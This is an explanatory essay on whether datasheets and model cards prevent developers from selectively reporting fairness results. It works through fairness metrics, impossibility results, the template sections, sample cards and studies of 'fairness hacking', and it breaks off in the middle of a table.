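# Datasheets and Model Cards, and Whether They Prevent Selective Reporting of Fairness Results

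## What the documents are and what selective reporting means

Datasheets and model cards are documents that developers of machine learning systems publish with their datasets and models. A datasheet answers a set of questions about a dataset: why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected it, and how others should use and maintain it. A model card is a short document that comes with a trained model and gives its intended uses, test data, metrics, results for different groups of people, and known limits. The largest AI developers also publish system cards, which are longer and cover a product's model together with its safeguards. The developer usually writes the document and decides which results to include, so it can leave out an unflattering fairness result. A document can be useful in other ways without making such an omission easier to spot or less likely.

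### Where the two documents came from

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with a document like the datasheet that accompanies every electronic component, which gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The seven authors, four of them at Microsoft Research, posted a first draft on 23 March 2018 and revised it over about two years. They tried the datasheet questions on two widely used datasets, then gave them to product teams at two large US technology companies and reviewed them with lawyers. They published the final version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. They were concerned that a model tends to do badly when its training or test data differ from the conditions of its use, and that it can reproduce social biases in the data. They acknowledged that finding a bias often requires labels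 for people's demographic groups, which dataset makers may not have, sometimes for privacy reasons.

The model card came a few months later. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed releasing every model with a one- or two-page record, as a companion to the datasheet. Eight of the nine authors, including Gebru, listed Google addresses. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. The model card centers on disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group, or combination of groups, instead of giving one overall figure.

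That demand exists because overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. If one person in ten in a test set belongs to a group for which the model errs a third of the time, and it errs on 1% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still about 96%. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found this kind of gap in commercial gender classifiers, with error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that such errors had come to light only after the models were in use and the people affected had spoken up.

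Results for single groups can also hide discrimination against people who belong to more than one. Mitchell and colleagues described a failed 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for factory work were men.

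### Four fairness metrics in one example

Anyone who breaks results down by group must also choose which results to report. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats two or more groups. There are many such metrics, and four of the most common are calculated from the confusion matrix, a table that counts people by what the model decided and what was true.

A model might select job applicants from two groups of 100 people each, with 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B.

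| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified, selected (false positives) | 10 | 16 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |

The model decides correctly for 80 people in each group, so accuracy by group gives no hint of a difference. The four metrics, with definitions that Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, set out in a common notation, split evenly:

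| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Selection rate: selected ÷ everyone | 50% | 32% | No |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate: unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
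| Predictive parity | Precision: qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 80% | 50% | No |

The model is equally likely to select a qualified applicant from group A or group B, and the same holds for unqualified applicants. This is a serious sense of "fair", but the model selects far fewer people from group B, and half of those it selects are unqualified, compared with a fifth in group A. An employer who noticed this might start to distrust every group B candidate the model selects.

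### Why no model passes every test

One might hope that a better developer would fix the two failures. In general this is impossible, and the obstacle is the base rate, the share of each group that is truly qualified (50% and 20% here). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that holds for any classifier within any group:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

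The equation follows from counting. The true positive rate and the base rate determine the number of true positives. Precision then determines the number of false positives, and dividing that by the number of unqualified people gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. To reach 80% precision in group B while still selecting 80% of its qualified people, the model could select only 4 of the 80 unqualified people. Group B's false positive rate would then be 5%, compared with 20% in group A, so the model would no longer satisfy equalized odds.

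Statistical parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is an average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by its base rate, the share of its members who are qualified. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their selection rates will generally differ. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, showed that a model can satisfy both criteria only if the base rates are equal or if it selects at random.

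When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy all these criteria at once. A perfect one would meet equalized odds and predictive parity, but it would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B and so fail statistical parity. Garg and colleagues showed that statistical parity and predictive parity can both hold if the true positive rates are inversely proportional to the base rates. In the example, a model that found 80% of group B's qualified people would then have to miss 68% of group A's.

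Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and its maker, Northpointe, had answered that it satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about their numbers. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that satisfied predictive parity could not also have equal error rates for the two groups.

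### The choice this leaves to the developer

Mathematics does not settle which fairness criterion to use, since fairness, as Chouldechova put it, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends heavily on how the model is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a screening test that triggers a second look, where equal false negative rates may matter most, with a decision to detain someone, where a false positive means locking up a person who would not have offended. The choice also depends on the available data. An employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it usually cannot compute a true positive rate. Statistical parity requires only the decisions, which is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on it, according to Bargh and colleagues.

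So a developer has good reasons to put one metric ahead of another, but the metric they can justify may also be the one that gives a convenient result. The developer of the hiring model could correctly report on a model card that it meets equalized odds, with the 80% and 20% figures beside the claim. A critic could use the same table to write, just as correctly, that the model's selections from group B are no better than a coin toss. Mitchell and colleagues recommended that developers list all the error rates and explain which they prioritized. Following that advice removes most of a developer's freedom to report metrics selectively, but the developer can still choose the groups, the test data and the cut-off score for selection. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, use that term for searching through such options for a result that looks fair, or unfair, as desired.

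### Selective reporting

Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish according to how they came out, with or without intent to mislead. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) traces the standard medical definition, which is older than model cards, to two statisticians, Hutton and Williamson. In 2000 they described researchers choosing which of their recorded variables to report "on the basis of the results". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to AI, giving the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result.

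Under this definition, whether reporting is selective depends on why a result is missing. A developer who chose two metrics in advance and reports both has not reported selectively, even if the model card contains little information, but a developer who ran twenty and dropped one because the result looked bad has. Someone who leaves out a bad result because they sincerely believe it is an error also reports selectively if they would never have questioned a good one.

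If the card for the hiring model gives true and false positive rates but not precision, readers do not see why. The developer may never have calculated it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers about such gaps for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* and traced some to a lack of methods or staff and others to a strategic decision to give the topic low priority. A developer may also avoid a test for fear of the result. That is evasive, but it leaves no result to conceal.

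The developer may instead have run the test, found 80% against 50%, and left the result out. If they left it out because of the gap, this is the simplest form of selective reporting.

The developer may also have run the test in many versions and reported only the best result. The card may then even include a precision figure, calculated with the cut-off and test set that gave the smallest gap between the two groups. Four metrics, three ways of grouping people, three test sets and three cut-offs make 108 possible results, of which the reader sees one. This form of selective reporting is the hardest to suspect because nothing on the page looks missing.

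Finally, the developer may have left the result out and given a reason. Mitchell and colleagues did this in one of their sample cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They listed skin type among the factors likely to affect performance but reported results only by age and gender, explaining that no public dataset of smiling faces had labels for the other factors. A reader of that card knows which results are missing but still has to trust the explanation.

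Medical reviewers have tried to tell such cases apart, and their experience shows why a missing result should not be taken as proof of selective reporting. *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2010) examined trials of magnesium for acute asthma. Eight trial reports gave no figures for hospital admission. The reviewers judged whether the researchers had probably measured it, then wrote to ask them. They were right about one of the eight trials, in which the researchers had measured admissions and found no difference between the groups. In three others, every patient was in hospital during the study, so the outcome did not apply. Two teams had not measured it, one gave an unclear answer, and one never replied. The reviewers did better with lung function, where they were right about three of four trials. They were specialists in a field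 with established conventions about what a trial should measure, so they had much more information to judge from than a reader of a model card has.

### Detecting and deterring

A document could work against selective reporting in two ways. It could help a reader discover that the developer left out a result (detection), or it could make the developer less likely to leave one out (deterrence).

Detecting selective reporting requires something to compare the document with, which is sometimes another part of the same document. Kirkham and colleagues describe how reviewers look for an outcome that appears in a trial's methods but not in its results, or for two outcomes so closely related that anyone who reported one must have measured the other. Fairness metrics are related in this way. A reader who knows group B's base rate (20%), true positive rate (80%) and false positive rate (20%) can use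 Chouldechova's equation to calculate the missing precision, which is 50%. The reader cannot do this calculation if the card omits the base rate, or for any group or test set that the developer left off the card. For those missing groups and test sets, the reader needs an outside record, such as a plan filed in advance, or an independent test of the model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation Cards* that readers of AI reports currently cannot reliably "identify what a report omits".

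Deterrence acts on the developer before publication and can occur without any detection. A developer who would have stayed silent about results by race, but would not write something false, may disclose them when faced with a direct question. Reputation can also encourage disclosure. Gebru and colleagues thought datasheets would let dataset makers distinguish themselves by their openness. Detection also happens without deterrence, when outsiders expose an omission but the developer suffers so little that the next card is no fuller. Researchers can test detection by planting an omission in a document and watching whether readers find it. To measure deterrence, they have to compare what developers publish with and without the document, or the obligation to produce it, and know what the developers had found.

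Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced the model card, wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardize cards enough to prevent misleading presentations of results, "whether intended or unintended", and they wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

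## What the two templates ask for, and what they leave to the author

Mitchell and colleagues doubted that the model card format could prevent misleading cards, because they had made it "flexible in both scope and specificity" to suit many kinds of model. How much room model cards and datasheets leave for selective reporting depends on how their questions are worded.

### The datasheet's seven groups of questions

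Gebru and colleagues wrote 57 questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each group ends with "Any other comments?"

| Group | Questions | What the dataset's makers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | Why they created the dataset, who they are and who paid |
| Composition | 16 | What the dataset contains, including its labels, gaps, errors and groups of people |
| Collection process | 12 | How and when they got the data, and whether the people in it consented |
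| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | 4 | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the original |
| Uses | 6 | What people have done with the dataset, and what they should not do with it |
| Distribution | 7 | Who can get it, when and on what terms |
| Maintenance | 8 | Who looks after it, corrects it and keeps old versions |

A datasheet describes data, so it contains no fairness results for a model. But it can show which groups the model's results could cover, because a developer can break results down only by groups labeled in the test data. The datasheet template includes the question "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" Dataset makers who answer yes should explain how they identified the groups and how large each one is. Suppose the datasheet for the hiring model's test set lists race among the labels, but the model card gives results only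 by sex. A reader who compares the two documents can tell that the developer could have reported results by race, but not whether the developer ever calculated them.

Two other questions concern flaws in the data. For "Is any information missing from individual instances?", the makers should describe what is missing and explain why. This question does not cover information they removed on purpose, but others do. If a sample is unrepresentative, the makers should explain why, for instance because they withheld some records, and the preprocessing questions mention the removal of records. The makers should also answer "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" and, under maintenance, they should link to any published list of corrections.

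Gebru and colleagues advised dataset makers to skip questions that do not apply and to answer as many of the others as they can, since a partial datasheet is better than none. They followed a stricter rule in their own sample datasheet, which covers a well-known collection of film reviews made by other researchers. When they could not find an answer, they marked it as unknown, so a reader knows that somebody looked, whereas a skipped question is as hard to interpret as a missing result.

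Gebru and colleagues revised some of the datasheet questions after watching product teams use early drafts. They rephrased questions that invited a bare yes or no, and moved the legal and ethical questions out of their own section because teams were more likely to answer them when they were mixed in with the others. After lawyers reviewed the draft, Gebru and colleagues also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. These changes encourage fuller answers from people who are willing to give them. Dataset makers can still change the questions, which Gebru and colleagues called "not intended to be prescriptive".

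### The model card's nine sections

| Section | What the developer describes |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Who developed the model, its date, version, type and license, and whom to contact |
| Intended Use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds and estimates of uncertainty |
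| Evaluation Data | The test sets, the reasons for choosing them and any preparation |
| Training Data | The same for the training data or, failing that, how groups are distributed in it |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks, possible harms and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as relevant groups absent from the test data |

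Four of these sections cover the choices through which a developer could report selectively.

Under *Factors*, the developer lists the factors that could foreseeably affect performance, explains how they identified them, and then lists the factors they report. The developer also answers the question "If the relevant factors and evaluation factors are different, why?" This is probably the best safeguard in either template, because it lets readers compare the two lists and see what is missing from the second. If the developer of the hiring model names race, sex, age and disability as relevant but reports only sex, every reader can see three gaps. But the developer writes both lists, so one who would rather not discuss disability can leave it off the first list too and avoid having to explain why it wasn't reported.

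Under *Metrics*, the developer states which performance measures they report and why these were "selected over other measures of model performance." They also justify the decision threshold, the score above which the model classifies a case as positive. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that a digital card should ideally have a slider so that readers could see the results at other thresholds.

The error rates they wanted developers to list, for models that sort cases into classes, are the four from the confusion matrix: the false positive and false negative rates, the false discovery rate (the share of positive decisions that are wrong) and the false omission rate (the share of negative decisions that are wrong). A reader can get more out of these than the developer may have intended. In group B of the hiring example, the false positive rate is 20%, the false negative rate is 20% and the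 false discovery rate is 50%. Chouldechova's equation, rearranged, gives the odds that a member of the group is qualified:

odds = 0.20 × (1 − 0.50) ÷ [0.50 × (1 − 0.20)] = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 mean a base rate of 20%. The selection rate is then 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 20% = 32%. The same calculation for group A gives 50%, so the reader can tell that the model fails statistical parity even if the developer never mentioned that metric.

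The central question under *Evaluation Data* is "Why were these datasets chosen?" The developer also describes any filtering, because dropping difficult cases can make a model look better. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the test sets to include public datasets that others could use, and to cover hard cases as well as typical ones. For a model meant for a workplace where the staff are demographically similar, they suggested one test set that matches the staff and another with people on whom the model might perform worse, such as children and the elderly.

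In *Quantitative Analyses*, the developer reports results for each factor and then answers "How did the model perform with respect to the intersection of evaluated factors?", with confidence intervals where possible. The intervals matter because many groups are small. The hiring model selected 16 of the 20 qualified people in group B and 40 of the 50 in group A. Both rates are 80%, but the 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) run from about 58% to 92% for group B and from 67% to 89% for group A. These results are compatible with equal treatment or a large gap in either direction. A developer who leaves out the intervals can present a chance match as evidence of fairness, and one who tries several small test sets has a good chance of finding such a match. Intersectional groups are even smaller. If half of group B's qualified applicants were women and the model selected eight of those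 ten, the interval would run from 49% to 94%.

### What neither template requires

Most of these prompts ask for reasons. Readers can't judge those reasons without knowing what else the developer could have reported, and both templates omit most of the records that would show this.

There is no field for listing every test the developer ran. The recommendation to list all values comes closest, but it concerns the four error rates of a classifier. A developer who tried three test sets and kept one can truthfully complete every section by describing only that one. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) found that the model card also does not prescribe how to link each capability tested in a general-purpose model to its benchmark, metric and prompt.

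Neither template includes a dated plan. Gebru and colleagues told dataset makers to read many of the datasheet questions before collecting any data, which may help them plan better, but the makers write their answers afterwards. A model card gives the model's date and version, but a reader of either document cannot tell whether the developer chose a metric before or after seeing the results.

The developer also does not have to publish the model's output for each test case, which a reader could use to calculate other metrics or form other groups. A public test set would partly substitute for these outputs, but only for readers who can run the model. The datasheet's question about "raw" data concerns the dataset before cleaning, not the model's outputs.

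Neither template requires anyone to sign as having checked the document. Mitchell and colleagues had developers identify themselves partly so that readers could spot conflicts of interest, and listed review by an external board as one example of what to mention under Ethical Considerations "if possible". A datasheet covers ethical reviews and their outcomes, but even a thorough review may not include comparing the finished document with the full set of test results.

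Finally, neither template sets a consequence for leaving a section blank, and as research proposals they had no power to enforce one. Mitchell and colleagues let developers tailor the sections and did not expect them to reveal proprietary training techniques. They envisioned pressure from users, who could compare models once cards became standard. By that logic, a developer who left a conspicuous gap might lose some business, provided that users noticed it and had a better-documented model to switch to.

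### The smile detector card

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards themselves. The first is for the smile detector, tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. The card gives all four error rates by age, by gender and by the two combined, with 95% confidence intervals. The combined results show that when the model labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for any other group. Men overall had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed more of their smiles.

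The Factors section lists eight things that might affect performance: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The card has results only for gender and age, which the developers attribute to a lack of public labels for the others. Under Caveats, they repeat that the test did not capture race or skin type, a known source of unequal errors. A reader could check the explanation by looking for a public dataset with the missing labels. The explanation depends on the decision to use only public data, since developers can also label photographs themselves.

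The choice of threshold is less well explained. All results are for a threshold of 0.5, and the card adds only that the four error types fall in the same range at that threshold, from 0.04 to 0.14. This is a weak reason for the choice because it describes the results. A threshold of 0.5 is a common default and not suspicious, but a reader of the printed card cannot see whether the gap for older men would widen at 0.4 or 0.6. The reason for the test set is just as brief: "Chosen as a basic proof-of-concept."

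This card is candid, with unflattering results and visible gaps. It shows that a willing author can use the template to disclose an omission. But the developers made the card to demonstrate their own proposal, so it is poor evidence of how a company with a product to sell would behave.

### The toxicity card

The second card covers the model behind Perspective API, a product from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The card compares versions 1 and 5 of the model on artificial sentences made by inserting identity terms such as "gay" into templates. The developers used artificial sentences because real comments about some groups are disproportionately toxic, and they warned that the sentences covered only a small set of cases. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual",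 and version 5 did better.

All these results use one metric, pinned AUC. AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Pinned AUC for a group is the AUC on a mix of comments that mention the group and an equal number drawn from the whole test set. The card's Metrics section defines pinned AUC but doesn't compare it with other measures, although the template asks for a comparison.

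In March 2019, two months after the model card paper appeared at its conference, pinned AUC's own inventors criticized the metric in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from a balanced test set of 77,000 artificial sentences, and repeated this 100 times. On average, version 1's pinned AUC for the term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the model looked less biased although it had not changed. A developer could therefore improve the figure by removing test sentences. The metric is reliable only when every group has the same proportion of toxic comments, which is rare in real data.

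The toxicity card used template sentences designed to avoid this imbalance, so the flaw does not undermine its figures. Another weakness matters more here. Pinned AUC is an average of four comparisons, and three good ones can hide a terrible one. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, separated them. One comparison, which they called BPSN AUC, is the probability that a harmless comment about the group scores lower than a toxic comment from the rest of the data. Their results come from versions 1 and 6 of the model:

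| Term | Version 1, pinned AUC | Version 1, BPSN AUC | Version 6, pinned AUC | Version 6, BPSN AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The 0.43 means that version 1 usually scored a harmless comment containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic comment without it. The pinned AUC of 0.85 makes the problem look moderate, but it is consistent with the 0.43. For this term, version 1 scored 0.98 when both comments mentioned the group and 1.0 when only the toxic one did. If it also scored about 1.0 on pairs from the rest of the data, the four scores average 0.85.

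The same researchers then tested both versions on a set of 1.8 million real comments, 450,000 of which had labels for the identities they mentioned, and found more bias than in the artificial sentences. Version 6 was better than version 1 on most measures for comments under 100 characters, but the two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. The researchers thought the correction might not have carried over to longer comments. The card's conclusion that the model had become fairer may therefore depend partly on its use of short artificial sentences.

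None of this suggests that Jigsaw chose pinned AUC to flatter its model. The card shows version 1's low scores, and Lucy Vasserman, who co-wrote it, also worked on both papers that exposed the metric's limits. The card misleads unintentionally. It gave readers one number for each term, and they could not have recovered the four comparisons from it. They could have found the problem by running the model, since both the service and the artificial sentences were public.

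### What related formats add

Several other groups proposed similar documents around the same time or later, and some addressed the gaps in the two templates.

One improvement is to require writers to disclose what they omit. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a description of language datasets that includes the demographics of both the speakers and the people who labeled the data. It argued that readers benefit from being told explicitly when information is unavailable. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, required anyone following their method to tell readers this. They also had the document's writers put their names and a version date on it, separately from those of the dataset, and recommended a mock interview in which an outsider goes through the questions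 with a project member.

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposes a label that doesn't rely on the author for every answer. Software can compute some parts from the data, and another part compares the dataset with an outside source such as the census. Gebru and colleagues had rejected automation because they wanted dataset makers to reflect on their work. Automation is better suited to preventing selective reporting, but a label's author still decides which parts to include. Only the basic description is compulsory, and the only figure in it that would reveal a gap in the data is the percentage of missing cells.

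IBM researchers proposed the strictest rules. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) described a supplier's declaration for AI services. They wanted suppliers to follow common standards rather than choose their own metrics and test conditions, because suppliers might pick flattering ones. A supplier could add results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and would name any third parties that had tested the service. The rule against removal protects only results that reach the document. Arnold and colleagues expected suppliers to fill in most of the FactSheet automatically during development, which could capture bad results before anyone could leave them out.

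The example in the FactSheets paper is less strict. The paper accepts "N/A" and "Proprietary" as valid answers to the opening questions, and in its sample FactSheet for an invented fingerprint service, the supplier answers "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors changes in performance. On fairness, the supplier reports testing the service on its own employees and other office workers in the building and finding no systematic difference between groups, but it gives no figures. Elsewhere it acknowledges that the service works less well for people with a history of manual labor, who are unlikely to be well represented in an office building.

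Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed Google's *Data Cards* with 12 teams at a large technology company. Readers wanted to know whether a team had withheld information or simply did not have it, and whether an analysis was missing because it was irrelevant or because it had found nothing. Writers often made this impossible to tell, because they put "N/A" when they were unsure and deleted questions they considered irrelevant. A finished card normally keeps the titles and answers but not the questions, so readers cannot see that a question was deleted.

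Pushkarna and colleagues responded by giving every new card two reviewers who did not know the dataset. Their comments were at first speculative and hard to act on, but became more useful once they had a form for rating the card from "Poor" to "Outstanding" on five qualities, including accountability, with evidence for each rating. Such a reviewer can object that a card is vague or has an unexplained gap, but cannot know about a result that the team calculated and never mentioned.

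## Demonstrations that one model can be reported as fair or unfair

Leaving out one result that a team calculated can reverse a model card's conclusion about fairness. Four groups of researchers have demonstrated this by testing models in many ways and comparing the results. They published the unflattering results along with the flattering ones, so their experiments show how much a developer could change a reported fairness result, but not how often developers do it.

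### Groups and metrics

Meding and Hagendorff distinguished two ways of searching for a convenient result. In intra-metric fairness hacking, the analyst keeps one fairness metric and adds or drops protected attributes. In inter-metric fairness hacking, the analyst keeps the attribute and tries different metrics. Scientists who search their data this way usually want a statistically significant finding, but a developer is more likely to want a gap small enough to attribute to chance, and a critic of the developer may want a large one.

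Testing a model for gaps on many attributes creates a multiple-comparisons problem. If the model treats two groups equally, a test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across 20 independent tests with no real gaps, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Meding and Hagendorff simulated an extreme case with 100 people, 1,000 random two-valued attributes and a model that was right 75% of the time regardless of attribute. Some attributes showed a clear gap and others showed none, so the same data could have been used to report the model as fair or unfair.

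The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must then pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm falls back to just under 5%. The correction also widens confidence intervals. The standard interval for the gap between two groups' rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± z × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and z is 1.96 for a single 95% interval. (The paper's printed version multiplies the two terms under the root instead of adding them.) The hiring model selected 50% of group A and 32% of group B, a gap of 18 percentage points with an interval from 5 to 31. If that comparison were one of 20, z would rise to 3.02 and the interval would run from −3 to 39. The gap would no longer be significant, although nothing about the model had changed.

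Meding and Hagendorff then turned to real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which covers Americans' use of health care. They trained a simple model to predict that use, and it was right for 86.4% of the people in the test set. The data contained 134 two-valued attributes, so an analyst could compare groups in 134 ways. For race, they found these gaps:

| Metric | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
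|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1% | −23.8% to −0.3% | −33.4% to 9.3% |
| Error rate | −6.4% | −10.1% to −2.7% | −13.1% to 0.4% |
| Statistical parity | −8.4% | −11.8% to −5.0% | −14.6% to −2.2% |

Before the correction, all three gaps are significant, because their intervals exclude zero. After it, only the gap in statistical parity is. (The paper's text gives error rate as the survivor, but that does not match its own table.)

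A developer can abuse the correction because it protects against false alarms. A developer who planned only one comparison, by race and on equal opportunity, needs no correction and has to report a significant gap. If the developer adds 133 other attributes, such as whether a person is widowed, they can truthfully report that the gap is not significant after a standard correction. The gap is still 12.1 points, and the corrected interval includes a gap of 33 points. A reader who sees only "not significant" may take this as evidence of equal treatment, when the added comparisons have just made the test too weak to establish whether there is a gap.

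Changing the metric, by contrast, changed which group the model appeared to be biased against. For race, 4 of 12 metrics pointed to bias against white people and 8 to bias against Black people. For widowhood, 2 pointed to bias against widowed people and 10 to bias against everyone else. Every metric falls on one side or the other, so these counts seem to record only the direction of each gap, even where it was small enough to be chance. The metrics also overlap. For example, the false positive and true negative rates always add up to 100%, so a gap in one means an equal and opposite gap in the other. Still, someone who wanted to argue for either side could have found a metric to cite.

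A larger test set would not solve this problem, as another of their simulations shows. They gave a hypothetical model an accuracy 70 points higher for one group than for the other. Most metrics showed a significant bias even after correction, but statistical parity, average odds and the base rate did not. The base rate describes the people, not the model, so it could hardly have shown the model's bias. The other two did not show it because opposite errors canceled out.

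Suppose half of each group is qualified. In the first group, a model selects 85% of the qualified people and 15% of the unqualified. In the second, it selects 15% of the qualified and 85% of the unqualified. The model is right about 85% of the first group and 15% of the second, but it selects half of each group and so satisfies statistical parity. The average odds difference is the average of the gaps between the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates. Here the gaps are 70 points in opposite directions, so the average is also zero. A developer could test this model on a million people and still correctly report that it satisfies both metrics.

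### Test data and grouping

A developer can change how fair a model appears without changing the metric. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, used a single metric and varied the people on whom they calculated it. They trained models to predict who had public health insurance, using US census survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. They combined the options for nine design choices, such as the type of model and how to treat age and income, to produce 61,440 models.

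They then evaluated every model in 28 ways by combining three more choices. They either compared white people with everyone else or kept nine race categories separate. If they had dropped small categories from a model's training data, they either dropped them from the test data too or kept them. They used either the whole test set or one of six parts of it, such as only Los Angeles, only San Francisco or only US citizens. Their metric was the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. It ranges from 0, meaning equal treatment, to 1. With more than two groups, it uses the largest gap between any two.

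For 94.51% of the models, this score changed by at least 0.9 depending only on the evaluation. Because the scale runs from 0 to 1, each of those models scored 0.1 or less in one evaluation and 0.9 or more in another. For 5.80% of the models, the score covered the whole range. A developer could therefore have presented almost any of these models as almost perfectly fair, while a critic could have presented the same model as about as unfair as the metric allows.

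These startling figures are probably due in large part to very small groups. The smallest race category made up 0.01% of the training data, and the two smallest together made up 0.33%. If a group in the test set has only two people with public insurance, the model's true positive rate for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of identifying each insured person, whatever their group, and three of the groups have two insured people each. There is a 26% chance that at least one of these three groups scores 0% and another scores 100%. The equalized odds difference would then be 1, the worst possible score, even though the model is equally likely to identify an insured person in any group.

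Simson and colleagues did not publish the number of people in each group or calculate how much of the spread came from small groups, but two of their results suggest that small groups contributed to it. They looked closely at one model with a typical amount of variation, which scored 0.638 on the full test set with all nine categories kept separate. Merging or dropping categories cannot increase the largest gap, so any higher score for this model must have come from using only part of the test data, where the small groups were even smaller. Across the 61,440 models, the most influential choice was how they split the data between training and testing, which alone explained 37.5% of the variation. The split affects the models a little, but it also determines which few members of the smallest groups end up in the test set.

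Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that several common summaries of the gaps between groups are too large on average. If the summary is the variance of the groups' rates, the average excess equals the average sampling variance of those rates, which grows as the groups shrink. Slides on this finding in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) add that such summaries "cannot be compared fairly across different grouping methods". A developer who uses two groups instead of nine therefore gets a better score on average, even if the model is equally fair to all nine.

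The low scores are not necessarily the accurate ones, because merging groups can remove a real gap as well as noise. Suppose a model identifies 80% of insured white people, 82% of those in a large minority group and 62% of those in a minority group a ninth of that size. If the two minority groups are merged, the model identifies 80% of them as well, and the 20-point gap between them disappears. Simson and colleagues saw such masking in their own data. Confidence intervals and group sizes would let a reader discount a score of 1 that rests on four people, but a reader who sees only "white" and "non-white" on a card cannot tell how the model performed on the smaller group.

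So the 94.51% is good evidence that a developer can choose the score, though it is weak evidence that these models were badly unfair to anyone. Simson and colleagues based their options on practices they had seen in published papers, which they chose not to name. They condemned some of these practices, such as leaving small minorities out of the test data.

### Train-test splits and new locations

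Developers usually divide their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. This random division can also determine which model looks fair. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses "d-hacking", short for "discrimination-hacking", to mean choosing a model because it looks fair on one sample when it may not look fair on others. A developer can do this deliberately or by accident.

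One study randomly split 2,754 Boston mortgage records ten times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, it trained four common types of model with software meant to equalize approval rates for men and women, then measured the remaining gap.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the split where logistic regression did best |
|---|---|---|
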